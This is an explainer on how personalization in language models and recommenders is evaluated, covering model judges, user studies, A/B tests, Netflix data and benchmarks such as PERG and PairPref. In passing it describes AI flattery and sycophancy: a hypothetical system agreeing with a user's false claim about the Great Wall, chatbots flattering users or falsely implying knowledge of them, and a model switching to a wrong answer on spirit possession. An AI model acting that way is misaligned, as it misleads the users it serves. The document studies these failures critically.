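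The scores add up to 1.5. Precision is this total divided by the number of generated aspects, 1.5 / 5 = 0.30, and recall is the total divided by the number of the user's aspects, 1.5 / 4 = 0.38. The final score is their F-measure, 2 × 1.5 / (5 + 4) = 0.33.

To test the method, the researchers took 100 LongLaMP requests, each with two generated texts, and had three people choose the text closer to the user's own in content and style. ExPerT agreed with the majority in 74% of cases. GEMBA and G-Eval, which each have a model give a single score, agreed in 69%, BERTScore in 59%, ROUGE-L in 50%, and BLEU and METEOR in 47%. The researchers included only requests on which the metrics disagreed, so word-overlap metrics probably do better on ordinary pairs. ExPerT's lead over the single-score methods is five cases out of 100, which is too small to be statistically significant at the 5% level, no matter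 which cases each method got right. Most of ExPerT's agreement came from content, as the content question alone gave 71% agreement and the style question alone 62%.

Salemi, Killingback and Zamani also replaced a growing share of users' profiles with other people's before generating the texts. The average ExPerT score fell in a straight line, which they take as a sign that the metric captures personalization. But any metric, including ROUGE, would show the same straight-line fall if it gave even slightly lower scores on average to texts generated from the wrong profile, because the overall average is a weighted mix of the fixed averages for right-profile and wrong-profile texts.

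ExPerT also did not reward the boastful sentence that led Gemma 2 to give higher scores, but it penalized the sentence too heavily. Its scores fell by as much as 43% on one dataset. If precision and recall started out equal, adding one unmatched aspect to six would lower the final score by about 8%, so the extra sentence must have changed other decisions as well.

The approach is still in use. In *MIRROR* (2026), a judge lists the content and style aspects of both texts, estimates precision and recall for content, and rates how well the styles match on a scale from 1 to 10.

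### A small scorer trained on judges' votes

Large judges are slow to run, so in *PerQ*, Macko and Pulver (2025) trained a much smaller model to imitate them. They had six language models write or adapt 25,200 texts in seven languages for X, Telegram or Signal. Three larger models rated how well each text fitted its platform, from 0 to 3, and the majority rating became the label. Different versions of the small model predicted the correct label for 64% to 70% of new texts, compared with 25% by chance, and their ratings had a Spearman correlation above 0.8 with the labels. Even the slowest version ran about 96 times as fast as the three judges together.

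PerQ inherits the judges' errors, and all three judges gave the same rating to only 43% of the texts. Macko and Pulver had no human ratings of their own, so they trained a similar scorer on news articles aimed at groups such as students or seniors. Its ratings correlated at 0.725 with those of five people on 109 articles, but it never correctly identified a rating of 2.

"Personalization" here means fit to a platform rather than to a person. The scorer receives the text but not the name of the platform it was written for, so a perfect post for X would get the same score if the request had been for Signal.

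### The same responses with and without the profile

*UXBench Pro*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University, measures how much information about the user changes a judge's verdict. It contains 1,000 requests from the logs of one Chinese AI assistant, all from conversations in which the user had given negative feedback. Each request comes with a profile of seven facets: the user's age, life stage, schooling, type of region, phone price, level of AI use and tendency in rating answers. A short description puts the facets into words, such as a well-educated, working-age adult in a major city who uses AI often, owns a high-end device and tends to be critical.

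Seven assistants answered every request with and without this description, and a judge compared the two responses. The responses stay fixed, so any change in the verdict comes from a change in the judge's input.

| What the judge sees about the user | Comparisons in which it prefers the generic response |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% |
| A scrambled profile | about 59% |
| The true profile | 54.8% |

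The middle figure follows from the researchers' finding that scrambling the profile removed 57% of the shift. About 4.4 of the 7.7 points between the other two figures therefore depend on having the right profile, while the other 3.3 appear even with a scrambled one. Any profile text may make a judge more favorable to personalized responses, but a scrambled profile is also partly right by chance because each facet has only a few categories.

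Personalized responses appear to lose by five to three when the judge is uninformed. They also lose with the informed judge, but narrowly, winning 45.2% of comparisons. This result depends on the mix of users in the sample. The informed judge preferred the personalized response in 62.8% of comparisons for "expressive" users, who give frequent and mixed feedback, and 61.3% for "critical" users, but only 43.9% for "lenient" users, 39.5% for "silent" users and 38.1% for "light" users, who give feedback only occasionally. Silent and light users make up 65.6% of the sample. Weighting the five groups equally would raise the overall figure to about 49%.

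The judge may have learned least about users who rarely give feedback. The researchers trained it on cases in which someone asked the assistant to regenerate an answer, assuming that the later answer was better. Asking for a new answer is a form of feedback, so these users can have contributed few of the cases.

Response length complicates the result further. Six of the seven assistants wrote shorter responses when they had the profile, and the more an assistant shortened them, the less the judge favored them (a correlation of 0.96). GPT-5.5, which didn't shorten its responses systematically, was the only assistant whose personalized responses won in all five groups, although it ranked sixth in overall quality. The shorter responses may have left out useful content, or the judge may be biased toward longer responses. Such a bias would be a serious fault here because excessive length was one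 of the users' most common complaints.

Profiles were more useful when the judge and the assistant had little other information about the user. The personalized response won 50.2% of comparisons when the request opened a conversation, 41.2% when there had been earlier turns, and 39.6% when there had been four or more. A user's earlier messages may reveal much of what a coarse profile contains.

The benchmark also has a language model play the user for several turns, rate its own experience and decide when to leave. Ranking the seven assistants by the share of these conversations that reached the user's goal gave an order similar to the judge's, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86. The simulated user's ratings should be interpreted with caution, because in a separate test of ten models playing the user, one kept the same four ratings throughout 82% of its conversations.

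### Testing judges on 800 real choices

Before using its judge, *UXBench Pro* tested it and 18 general models on 800 pairs of responses, with users' preferences taken from logs. Some users had chosen between two answers, and others had asked for a new one. The pairs are divided equally among four reasons the preferred response was better: it recognized the user's current state, inferred an unstated need, suited the user's style, or respected a long-term preference.

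The table shows how often each kind of judge picked the response the user preferred. Random guessing would score 0.50. The rows for the general models, which received instructions but no special training, are averages of the published scores.

| Judge | State | Need | Style | Long-term preference | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General models, no profile | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
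| General models, with profile | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Trained judge, no profile | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Trained judge, with profile | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Human annotators | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Individual general models scored between 0.55 and 0.65 without the profile, and the best scored 0.67 with it. More reasoning before the verdict helped one of the four models tested and hurt the other three.

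Most of the trained judge's advantage came from comparing responses directly. A model trained on the same kind of data to score each response separately reached 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the trained judge. A model trained on likes and dislikes of single responses reached 0.53. But the trained judge may have an unfair advantage over the general models, because some of the test pairs come from the same kind of log as its training data. It could have learned how regenerated answers tend to differ from first attempts.

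Profiles helped mainly on style, where all 19 judges improved and the average gain was 10.7 percentage points. The content of the profile mattered. Replacing the profile with empty text changed the trained judge's overall result by 0.1 points, while reversing all seven facets changed it by 7.3 points overall and 17.4 on style. Changing only the user's expertise changed the style result by 11 points, and changing the region had almost no effect. A stricter test of whether the judge interpreted technical skill correctly found no significant effect.

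Human annotators picked the user's preferred style in 81% of pairs, apparently after seeing only the conversation and the two responses. If they had no profile, people could infer much of what the models needed a profile to get right about style. The 81% figure may be somewhat high, because people checked the pairs before the researchers included them and may have removed the ambiguous ones.

All of these results come from one company's assistant and from profiles that describe types of people more than individuals. The trained judge is also built on Hunyuan-3, a Tencent model and one of the seven assistants it ranks. Hunyuan-3 came third, so any bias toward it wasn't enough to put it first, but the researchers don't report a ranking from an unrelated judge.

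### Judges that never see the user

Without user context, a judge has to give the same verdict for everyone who makes the same request. If 70% of users prefer response A and 30% prefer response B, it can be right for at most 70% of them, and it will count every successful adaptation to the other 30% as a mistake. Such a judge would probably prefer System Same's balanced summary to the one System Fitted wrote for Alice, because the balanced summary covers more of the article. Spohn and colleagues found that it can also err in the opposite direction, by rewarding responses that falsely imply knowledge of the user.

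An uninformed judge's score is therefore weak evidence of whether personalization worked. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how often a judge can pick the personalized response from general quality alone. For each of 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the criteria of the person asking and one that avoided them. By default, the judges saw no profile. If the two responses had differed only in ways that matter to that person, the judges should have picked the one that met the criteria about half the time. The best judge picked it for 72% to 76% of questions, depending on the subject.

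The researchers present this as a failure to personalize and attribute the above-chance results to overlap between personal criteria and what people want in general. Their human ratings support that explanation. Annotators rated the preferred responses between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others between 4.30 and 4.55, so the preferred responses were also better by ordinary standards. The best judge was Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the responses and may have detected which ones followed the instructions more naturally.

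### One profile for the writer and the judge

Showing the judge a profile creates a different problem if the system being scored has read the same text. *Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) tested a travel planner on 20 invented people, whose browsing histories came from eight participants playing the roles. The planner received varying amounts of information about each person, while the judge always received the basic profile and the detailed browsing history. Both the planner and the judge used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

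| What the planner received | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.28 |
| Basic profile | 3.30 |
| Profile and detailed categories of interest | 4.20 |
| Profile and full browsing history | 4.32 |

The scores rise as the planner sees more of the information the judge has. This could be because the plans suit the person better, or because they only repeat more of what the judge is reading. For example, a plan that suggests hot springs to someone who has just spent an hour looking at them may score well even if that person has already booked one. Using the same model as planner and judge adds to the risk, because both are likely to make the same guesses about what a person's history implies.

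Maeda and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with the average ratings of eight people and found correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 on three criteria. The averages were reliable, so noise in the human ratings explains little of the disagreement. Based on the reported agreement between raters, one additional person's ratings would probably correlate with the average at roughly 0.5 to 0.65.

When human annotators work from the same profile as a judge, high agreement between them doesn't show that the user would agree too. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90% of comparisons. The annotators were computer science students who read the same profile as the judge, so the test shows only that both interpret the text similarly. Judges and annotators can also differ over how to treat a profile,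 and Zhang, Liu and August found that several judges gave extra credit for mentioning the user's traits outright.

Profiles often contain too little information for anyone to judge from. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't help much in predicting which drinks they like, as Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) point out in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* They gave models a description of a real person and asked which of two answers that person had chosen or written. GPT-4, the best model at the time, was right 95% of the time on a dataset in which one answer directly reflected the profile, but 73% of the time on preferences between chatbot responses, 64% on survey questions and 59% on reactions to distressing news.

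People did about as well as GPT-4 when given the same information. On 300 of the survey questions, the majority of three annotators was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. A better judge could not have recovered much of what the profile left out, but GPT-4 could partly identify the cases in which it had enough information. It was right on 80% of the survey questions for which it reported a certainty of at least 80 out of 100, but these made up only 16% of the questions. Scoring only those cases makes the judge more dependable but leaves out most of the evaluation, including the users whose tastes are hardest to guess.

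Richer profiles don't guarantee better judgments. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* gave four judges real users' papers, past actions and highlighted passages, along with six worked examples. The judges were no better at predicting whether those users would be satisfied than a rule that always gave the most common answer.

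## What users say and do

A judge with a detailed profile still has to guess what the user would think. Researchers can avoid the guess by asking users about the outputs they receive or by recording what users do with them.

### Noticing personalization

Perceived personalization is how tailored an output seems to the person receiving it. It can differ from actual personalization, which depends on whether the system used that person's context. People may miss an adaptation that nobody points out, and a generic output may happen to suit them.

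In a 2016 study of advertising banners, Li found that perceived personalization made people respond more favorably to a message, while actual personalization did not. *Influence of personalization on online customer experience* (Lambillotte, Magrofuoco and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to a furniture website. Its 59 participants chose their four favorite products in each of four categories and returned to the site five days later. Each person in one group then saw their own favorites on the first pages, while the other group saw the unchanged site. Participants then rated how personalized the site seemed and how well its content fitted their tastes and expectations.

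| Group | Average fit, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Site was personalized | 5.3 |
| Site was unchanged | 5.1 |
| Participant perceived personalization | 5.48 |
| Participant did not perceive it | 4.8 |

Only the difference between the last two rows is statistically significant. Participants were randomly assigned to see the personalized site or not, but the last two groups were based on their own answers. Someone who liked the site may have rated it highly on everything, so the result doesn't show that perceiving personalization caused the better fit. The sample was also small. The reported test implies that the effect of actual personalization could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7, and the upper end is as large as the difference for perceived personalization.

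*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that people rated favorable predictions about themselves as more personalized than unfavorable ones. A chatbot could therefore raise its personalization score by flattering users. Similarly, in Spohn and colleagues' experiment, pretending to know the user raised a model judge's ratings.

Users can also fail to recognize personalization when it is present. *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026) tested a tool that adapted its exercises to what users wrote. Users rated its personalization at 3.39 on average, compared with 3.40 for the control. One participant found the reflection steps relevant but felt that a timer in the same activity had nothing to do with them, so a single rating can hide large differences between parts of an activity.

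Even when people notice personalization, they may not value it. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial of relationship advice, participants rated the two personalized models as more personalized than the control, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations, but not as more useful, competent or appropriate. With about 330 people in each group, the trial would probably have detected even fairly small differences.

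After the first session, people using either of the two personalized models were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less inclined to take the model's advice than the control group. One of the models personalized its responses using earlier conversations, but it had none in the first session. Its instructions to personalize may have made people less inclined to take its advice even before it had any user context.

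People's reports also differed from their behavior. All three groups described their conversations as equally intimate, but the number of personal disclosures in their messages rose faster among people whose model remembered earlier sessions. This analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of outcomes tested.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on decisions made with an AI assistant, found a similar gap between noticing an effect and liking it. Personalizing the assistant to the user's context raised its perceived influence from 4.46 to 5.20 but had no detectable effect on seven other ratings, including response quality and trust. The researchers could rule out all but small effects on six of those seven. Personalizing the assistant's style changed none of the eight ratings.

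### Three annotators and 50 chatbot users

In *Re-Centering Humans*, Zhang, Liu and August took 550 conversations by 50 users from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and divided personalization into three stages. A system has to infer facts about the user, select those that matter for a new request, and use them to write a better response. Three annotators recruited through the survey platform Prolific, not the users themselves, judged all three stages.

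In the first stage, a language model listed facts about each user, and the annotators judged whether the conversations supported each fact. They made 5,949 judgments on 1,983 facts from 47 WildChat users and 30 synthetic ones. The share of problematic facts was 22 percentage points higher for the WildChat users than for the synthetic ones. More than half of the 1,225 doubtful or rejected facts were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. In other cases, the model mistook details of the task for facts about the user. After a request for a fictional cover letter, for example, it recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience.

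These errors can often be corrected. In a test on 250 facts, a small model trained on the annotators' labels flagged unsupported facts and sent them back for revision, which raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

For the second stage, the researchers paired users' facts with 41 requests from another dataset and collected 11,919 judgments of whether a fact should affect the response. Each annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the five language models marked 40% to 60%. No more than 37% of any model's selections were right. If only a fifth of the facts are relevant, a model that marks half of them can be right on at most 40% of its selections.

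The models also agreed with one another more than the annotators did. Average Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.60 between models, 0.43 between annotators, and 0.30 between a model and an annotator. Agreement among several model judges is therefore poor evidence that people would agree with them.

The third stage compared personalized responses with generic ones, and 54.6% of the personalized responses were no better. Annotators gave a separate rating for each relevant fact, from 1 for a strong preference for the generic response to 5 for a strong preference for the personalized one. The 54.6% includes neutral ratings of 3 as well as preferences for the generic response. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favor of personalization. The 1,101 ratings cover only 80 pairs of responses, which is too few to rank the five models reliably.

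The same five models also judged the responses.

| Judge | Average rating | Spearman correlation with the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.376 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.111 |

Every model overestimated the benefit of personalization. Llama-3.3-70B overestimated it most, although its ratings had the highest rank correlation with the annotators' ratings. This is possible because rank correlation depends only on the order of the ratings.

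The low correlations are limited evidence against the judges, because the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325. At that level of agreement, a fourth annotator's ratings would correlate with the average of the other three at about 0.44, not far above the best model's correlation. The judges' inflated averages are stronger evidence against them. The inflation may be partly because several judges gave higher scores for mentioning the user's traits. The annotators' ratings were almost the same with and without such mentions.

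The study cannot show how the 50 users would have rated the responses, since they neither wrote the requests nor saw the answers. Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, the researchers' own account of the study, also warns against treating the annotators' averages as a standard for everyone. People want different things from a response, and averaging removes the differences that personalization is supposed to address.

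### Researchers judging their own reports

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, published in March 2026, asked users for their views in a test of MyScholarQA, a tool that infers a researcher's profile from papers they select. For each question, the tool proposes ways to tailor the answer, such as adding a section on metrics, then writes a report following the proposals the researcher approves.

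The tool was first tested in a conventional offline evaluation with synthetic users and a model judge. When shown the user's profile, the judge chose the personalized proposals over generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons. In a pilot study of an early version, five real users liked the two kinds of proposals about equally.

The main study consisted of 90-minute interviews with 21 computer science researchers who already used similar tools. They brought their own papers and questions and made 1,044 judgments of profiles, proposals and reports. They were satisfied in 73% of cases. The interviews didn't include a generic version, so this figure doesn't show how much personalization improved satisfaction.

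Users complained of nine common flaws that the offline metrics had missed. Profiles generalized from one paper to the researcher's work as a whole. Proposals were often too narrow, and reports too vague. Some flaws would be hard to find without asking users, such as profile information that was accurate but that the user considered unimportant.

The four model judges described earlier had to predict these complaints. For each kind of flaw, the researchers combined every disliked output with two that the same user had liked. Always answering "liked" was therefore right two-thirds of the time, and no judge did significantly better. The test was hard because one of the two liked outputs closely resembled the disliked one in style. It was also fairly small, with about 280 disliked outputs divided among 20 kinds of complaint, so it might not have detected a judge with a little skill.

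Users' judgments also have limits. Participants could say whether a report seemed likely to save them time, but not whether it eventually did. Some avoided ambitious proposals because they doubted that the tool could carry them out. Studies with users are also rare. Of 31 papers on personalization at a major language-processing conference in 2025, only two included tests with the system's intended users.

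### What A/B tests measure

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a service and compares what they do. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the versions. If one version is personalized and the other is generic, the test measures the effect of personalization on whatever behavior the service records. If both are personalized, it measures only the difference between the two personalization methods.

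Detecting small effects requires large tests. Suppose about 10% of users click on a recommendation. The measured difference between two groups then has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points with 10,000 users in each group, and about 0.08 points with a million in each.

The usual outcomes are all indirect measures of how well a system fits its user. A click shows that a headline or picture attracted someone who hadn't yet read or watched the item. Watching time reflects the item itself better, but it can also rise because people watch more things they like less. Retention, the share of users who stay with a service, reflects their experience as a whole, but it changes slowly and also depends on prices and competitors. Netflix optimizes its recommender for faster signals, such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, as proxies for retention.

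A Netflix experiment shows how these measures can diverge. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the recommender over 60 days in early 2025, with 8.56 million subscribers. One group kept the version from the start of the test, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it.

The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37%, plays by 0.62% and the number of positive ratings by 0.57%. But users gave positive ratings to a slightly smaller share of the titles Netflix asked them to rate. The share of played titles that users watched for at least 30 minutes also fell slightly. Because plays rose more than hours, the average play became about 0.25% shorter. The ratio of positive to negative ratings did not change detectably.

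The number of titles a person likes can rise even as the share she likes falls. For example, someone who used to like 8 of the 10 films she watched each month might now like 9 of 12, which lowers the share from 80% to 75%. Aridor and colleagues suggest that something similar happened on Netflix. People tend to like each additional title less, and the new recommendations led them to watch more titles. The researchers tried to separate these extra plays from the rest but could not establish whether the newly chosen titles fitted better or worse.

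The improved recommender also gave users more varied recommendations. The researchers used a common measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of each title's share of all recommendations, and it fell by 5.7%. For lists of equal length without repeats, this sum is proportional to the average number of titles that two users' lists share. Inter-user distance therefore probably rose along with total viewing, even though the titles people played fitted them no better on average. All six researchers worked for Netflix during the project.

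### When offline and online rankings disagree

Offline tests can favor a recommender that does badly with live users. Garcin, Faltings and colleagues reported in *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (2014) that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy on stored clicks from a Swiss news site and the worst on the live site.

The stored clicks came from three weeks when the site had no recommendations. Readers had mostly clicked on what the front page showed them, so popular stories were easy to predict. On the live site, many readers had already seen those stories when the recommender suggested them.

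In the live test, the best performer was a context-tree recommender, which predicts what a reader will open next from the sequence of stories they have opened during the visit. It improved the click-through rate, the share of displayed recommendations that readers clicked, by 11% over all visits. The largest improvement, 35%, came on long visits, where the rate was 13.1%, compared with 9.7% for random stories.

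Garcin and colleagues also report that visits became 2.5 times as long. This evidence is weaker because it comes from comparing visits where someone clicked a recommendation with visits where nobody did. People who want to read a lot are more likely to click on anything, including recommendations. Randomly assigning recommenders to visits doesn't remove that difference.

Later researchers have looked for offline metrics that do predict online results. In *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*, Maksai, Garcin and Faltings (2015) combined accuracy with diversity, catalogue coverage and serendipity, a measure of useful surprises. Their model predicts online performance from all of these metrics, so a site can adjust its recommender without running an A/B test for each setting.

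Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, tested whether offline metrics predict shoppers' behavior at OTTO, an online retailer. They used a single model that can favor different offline metrics for different groups of shoppers. If the group with the higher score on a metric also buys more, that metric is a useful guide to sales. They found that offline metrics were significantly related to clicks, purchases after a click, and units sold. A retailer could use the same method to choose a metric for the outcome it cares about.

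A/B tests can also pick the wrong winner. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) shows that they can do so more often than offline evaluation, even though they measure each algorithm's performance more precisely. The reason lies in the error of a difference:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

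In an A/B test, different people use each algorithm, so the errors in the two estimates are independent. If each estimate has a standard error of 1, their difference has a standard error of √2, or about 1.41. An offline comparison scores both algorithms on the same stored data, so their errors tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. Even if each offline estimate has a standard error of 2, a correlation of 0.9 between the errors reduces the standard error of the difference to √(4 + 4 − 7.2), or about 0.89.

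This advantage applies only to random error. On the Swiss news site, the stored clicks systematically favored popular stories, and sharing the data between algorithms would not have corrected that bias.

### What Netflix's recommendations are worth

A service could measure the gain from personalization by testing it online against generic recommendations, but it may not want to give millions of customers worse recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the gain with a statistical model of what people choose on Netflix. The study used 35 days of viewing by about two million American users, who could choose from around 7,000 titles.

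The model gives each title a value v for each viewer, made up of how well it matches the viewer's taste and a bonus if Netflix recommends it. It infers taste from what the person has watched before. On a given day,

probability of choosing title j = exp(v for title j) / (1 + sum of exp(v) over all titles),

where the 1 stands for watching nothing.

The main difficulty in measuring the effect of recommendations is that Netflix recommends titles people might have watched anyway. The researchers used the fact that Netflix chooses some recommendations partly at random to learn how viewers respond. Two viewers with the same recorded history can therefore see different recommendations, and the researchers compared what such viewers watched to estimate how much a recommendation increases viewing.

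They then simulated replacing the recommender Netflix was using with others, and the table shows the estimated changes. Engagement is the probability of watching something on a given day, and concentration is again the sum of squared shares, this time of viewing.

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |
| Popularity baseline | −12% | +42.5% |
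| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

If recommendations were random, engagement would still be 84% of its current level, partly because people can search for what they want. Recommending the most popular items to everyone would recover only a quarter of the loss. Personalization accounts for the other three-quarters, and a method as simple as matrix factorization would provide two-thirds of personalization's share.

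Zielnicki and colleagues also divided the effect of recommendations on individual titles into three parts. Suppose an average viewer has a 0.047 chance of watching a film without a recommendation and 0.130 with one. For the viewers to whom Netflix actually recommends it, the chances are 0.269 and 0.525. The gap between a targeted viewer with the recommendation and an average viewer without it is 0.525 − 0.047 = 0.478, which consists of

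selection = 0.269 − 0.047 = 0.222,

exposure = 0.130 − 0.047 = 0.083,

targeting = (0.525 − 0.269) − 0.083 = 0.173.

Selection reflects the greater interest targeted viewers already had, exposure is the effect the recommendation would have on anyone, and targeting is its extra effect on the people who receive it. On Netflix, the shares were 51.3% for selection, 6.8% for exposure and 41.9% for targeting. Moderately popular titles gained most from targeting.

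The large share for targeting partly reflects the model's assumptions. The model gives a title the same bonus for every viewer, adding 1.1 to v for both groups in the example. Under the formula, this bonus raises the probability of watching by a larger amount for people who already like the film, unless they are almost certain to watch it. The model therefore cannot show whether some people respond more to recommendations for reasons other than taste.

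To check the model, the researchers ran a randomized experiment with eight groups of about a million users. Each group saw more of one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and less of the others. The predicted and actual shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86. This is good evidence that the model works for changes of that size, which were similar to those in Netflix's routine tests. Replacing every recommendation with a popular or random title is a much bigger change, so the estimates of 12% and 16% depend more on the model.

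The researchers think the estimates are probably too low, because the model leaves out the trust people would lose in recommendations that got worse. But the estimates could also be too high, because the researchers did not tune their version of matrix factorization, and a better version might have lost less than 4%.

Netflix supplied the data and ran the experiment. Five of the six researchers were employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth had been a paid contractor. They present engagement as a measure of value to the company and make no precise claim about how much viewers benefit.

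## When adapting to the user makes answers worse

Some questions have the same right answer for everyone, and many personal details are irrelevant to what a user is asking. A system that adapts anyway can look highly personalized while giving worse answers. In Wang and colleagues' field test, for instance, the same medical question got all four possible answers across different users' accounts.

### Two users and two questions

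Suppose Emma is a vegetarian. Frank eats everything, and he once wrongly told his chatbot that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Both now ask whether it is, and what to cook for dinner.

Three invented systems answer Emma and Frank. System Uniform tells both users the truth about the Wall and suggests lentil curry to both. System Indiscriminate tells Emma the truth but agrees with Frank, and suggests curry to Emma and steak to Frank. System Selective tells both the truth, and also suggests curry to Emma and steak to Frank. In the table, the distance between two answers is 0 if they agree in substance and 1 if they don't.

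| System | Distance, Wall | Distance, dinner | Average distance | Dinner minus Wall | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Indiscriminate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Selective | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The average distance rewards difference on both questions, so it ranks System Indiscriminate first, partly because that system misinforms Frank. Subtracting one distance from the other rewards difference only where the right answer depends on the user, so it ranks System Selective first. Responsiveness also ranks System Selective first if Emma and Frank want entirely different dinners, because their references for the Wall question are the same and identical answers to it count as a perfect match.

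None of these scores measures whether the answers are correct, so System Selective would score just as well if it told both users that the Wall is visible. The distance must also ignore differences in wording, because a child and an astronomer may need different explanations of the same fact.

### Preferences that fit only some situations

Two recent benchmarks use the same kind of subtraction. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had ten models write formal messages for invented users to recipients such as tax agents and loan officers. Each user had five stored preferences, such as a humorous tone or bold formatting, and human annotators decided which ones suited each message. A good model would apply all the suitable preferences and none of the unsuitable ones.

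Gemini 3 Pro applied 88.7% of the suitable preferences and 86.5% of the unsuitable ones. GPT-5.2 applied 87.3% of the suitable preferences but only 41.0% of the unsuitable ones. A test that included only suitable preferences would have rated the two models almost equally. When the prompt told Gemini 3 Pro to leave out unsuitable preferences, it applied only 12.8% of them, while still applying 84.9% of the suitable ones.

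Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, compare two situations for the same user. In one of their 1,227 pairs, someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation the user has enough credit for it, and in the other only enough for coffee from an urn. They define

selectivity = (use of the preference when it fits) − (use when it doesn't fit).

A model that always or never uses the preference scores 0 points, and a perfect model scores 100. When the models chose from four written replies, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score of the eight, 64.9 (76.4 − 11.5), and Grok 4.6 had the lowest, 17.7.

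Models did much worse when they wrote their own answers than when they chose from a list. The same subtraction gives GPT-6 Astra 10.9 points for written answers, compared with 56.6 for choices. Across the eight models, both answers were right in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee from the list, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop.

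Strict scoring explains some of these failures. A pair fails if the model judge finds any trace of the preference in the answer that should ignore it. Even when models weren't given the preference, the judge gave these answers average scores of 7.5 to 15.8 out of 100 for using it. With the preference in the prompt, the averages were 65 to 84, so most of the problem comes from the models rather than the scoring.

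### Losing right answers

Even when a question has one right answer, a model can tailor its explanation to the user, because people like different kinds of explanation. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do this without changing the answer. Its benchmark, PERG, pairs about 7,200 multiple-choice questions with preferences such as wanting background information or practical examples.

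PERG starts from the questions that a model answers correctly without a preference. It then adds the preference and computes three error rates:

- **Breakage rate** is the share of these questions that the model now gets wrong.
- **Alignment failure** is the share of responses that don't follow the preference, according to a model judge.
- **Robustness error** is the share with either fault.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly when given no user preference. When a preference is added, it gets four of those 80 wrong and ignores the preference on six. One question is in both groups, so nine are affected in total. The breakage rate is 4/80 = 5%, alignment failure is 6/80 = 7.5%, and robustness error is 9/80, or about 11%.

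The model might also correct three of its 20 earlier mistakes, so its total falls only from 80 to 79. The breakage rate ignores these gains, but Okite and colleagues report a fourth number, performance variation, from which they can be calculated. It is 1 minus the ratio of questions answered correctly both times to questions answered correctly at least once, here 1 − 76/83 = 8.4%. The table includes gains calculated from the published figures. All columns are percentages of the questions the model answered correctly without a preference.

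| Model | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Preference not followed | Robustness error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.1 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.6 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.5 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 17.3 |
| Janus 7B | 21.9 | 44.4 | 19.5 | 34.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.3 | 12.7 | 12.4 | 33.8 |

Mistral 7B lost twice as many right answers as it gained, so adding preferences to the prompt clearly made it less accurate. For GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, the gains nearly cancelled the losses. Many of the answers they lost may have been low-confidence ones that almost any change to the prompt could reverse. Llama 3.3 70B lost 5.5% of its right answers when the prompt contained five irrelevant preferences, such as one for vegan skincare, almost the same share as with one relevant preference. Janus, a model trained on prompts containing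 preferences, gained far more right answers than it lost.

A perfect breakage rate is 0, but a realistic target is the noise floor, which an evaluator could estimate by adding neutral text of the same length as the preference. Losses above that floor are harmful, because none of PERG's preferences should change the right answer. One model correctly denied that evil spirits can possess people, but when the user wanted background information, it described various cultures' beliefs and changed its answer to yes. Some lost answers are less serious. Another model chose "A cat has nine lives" over "A cat can only die once", but explained that this was only a saying.

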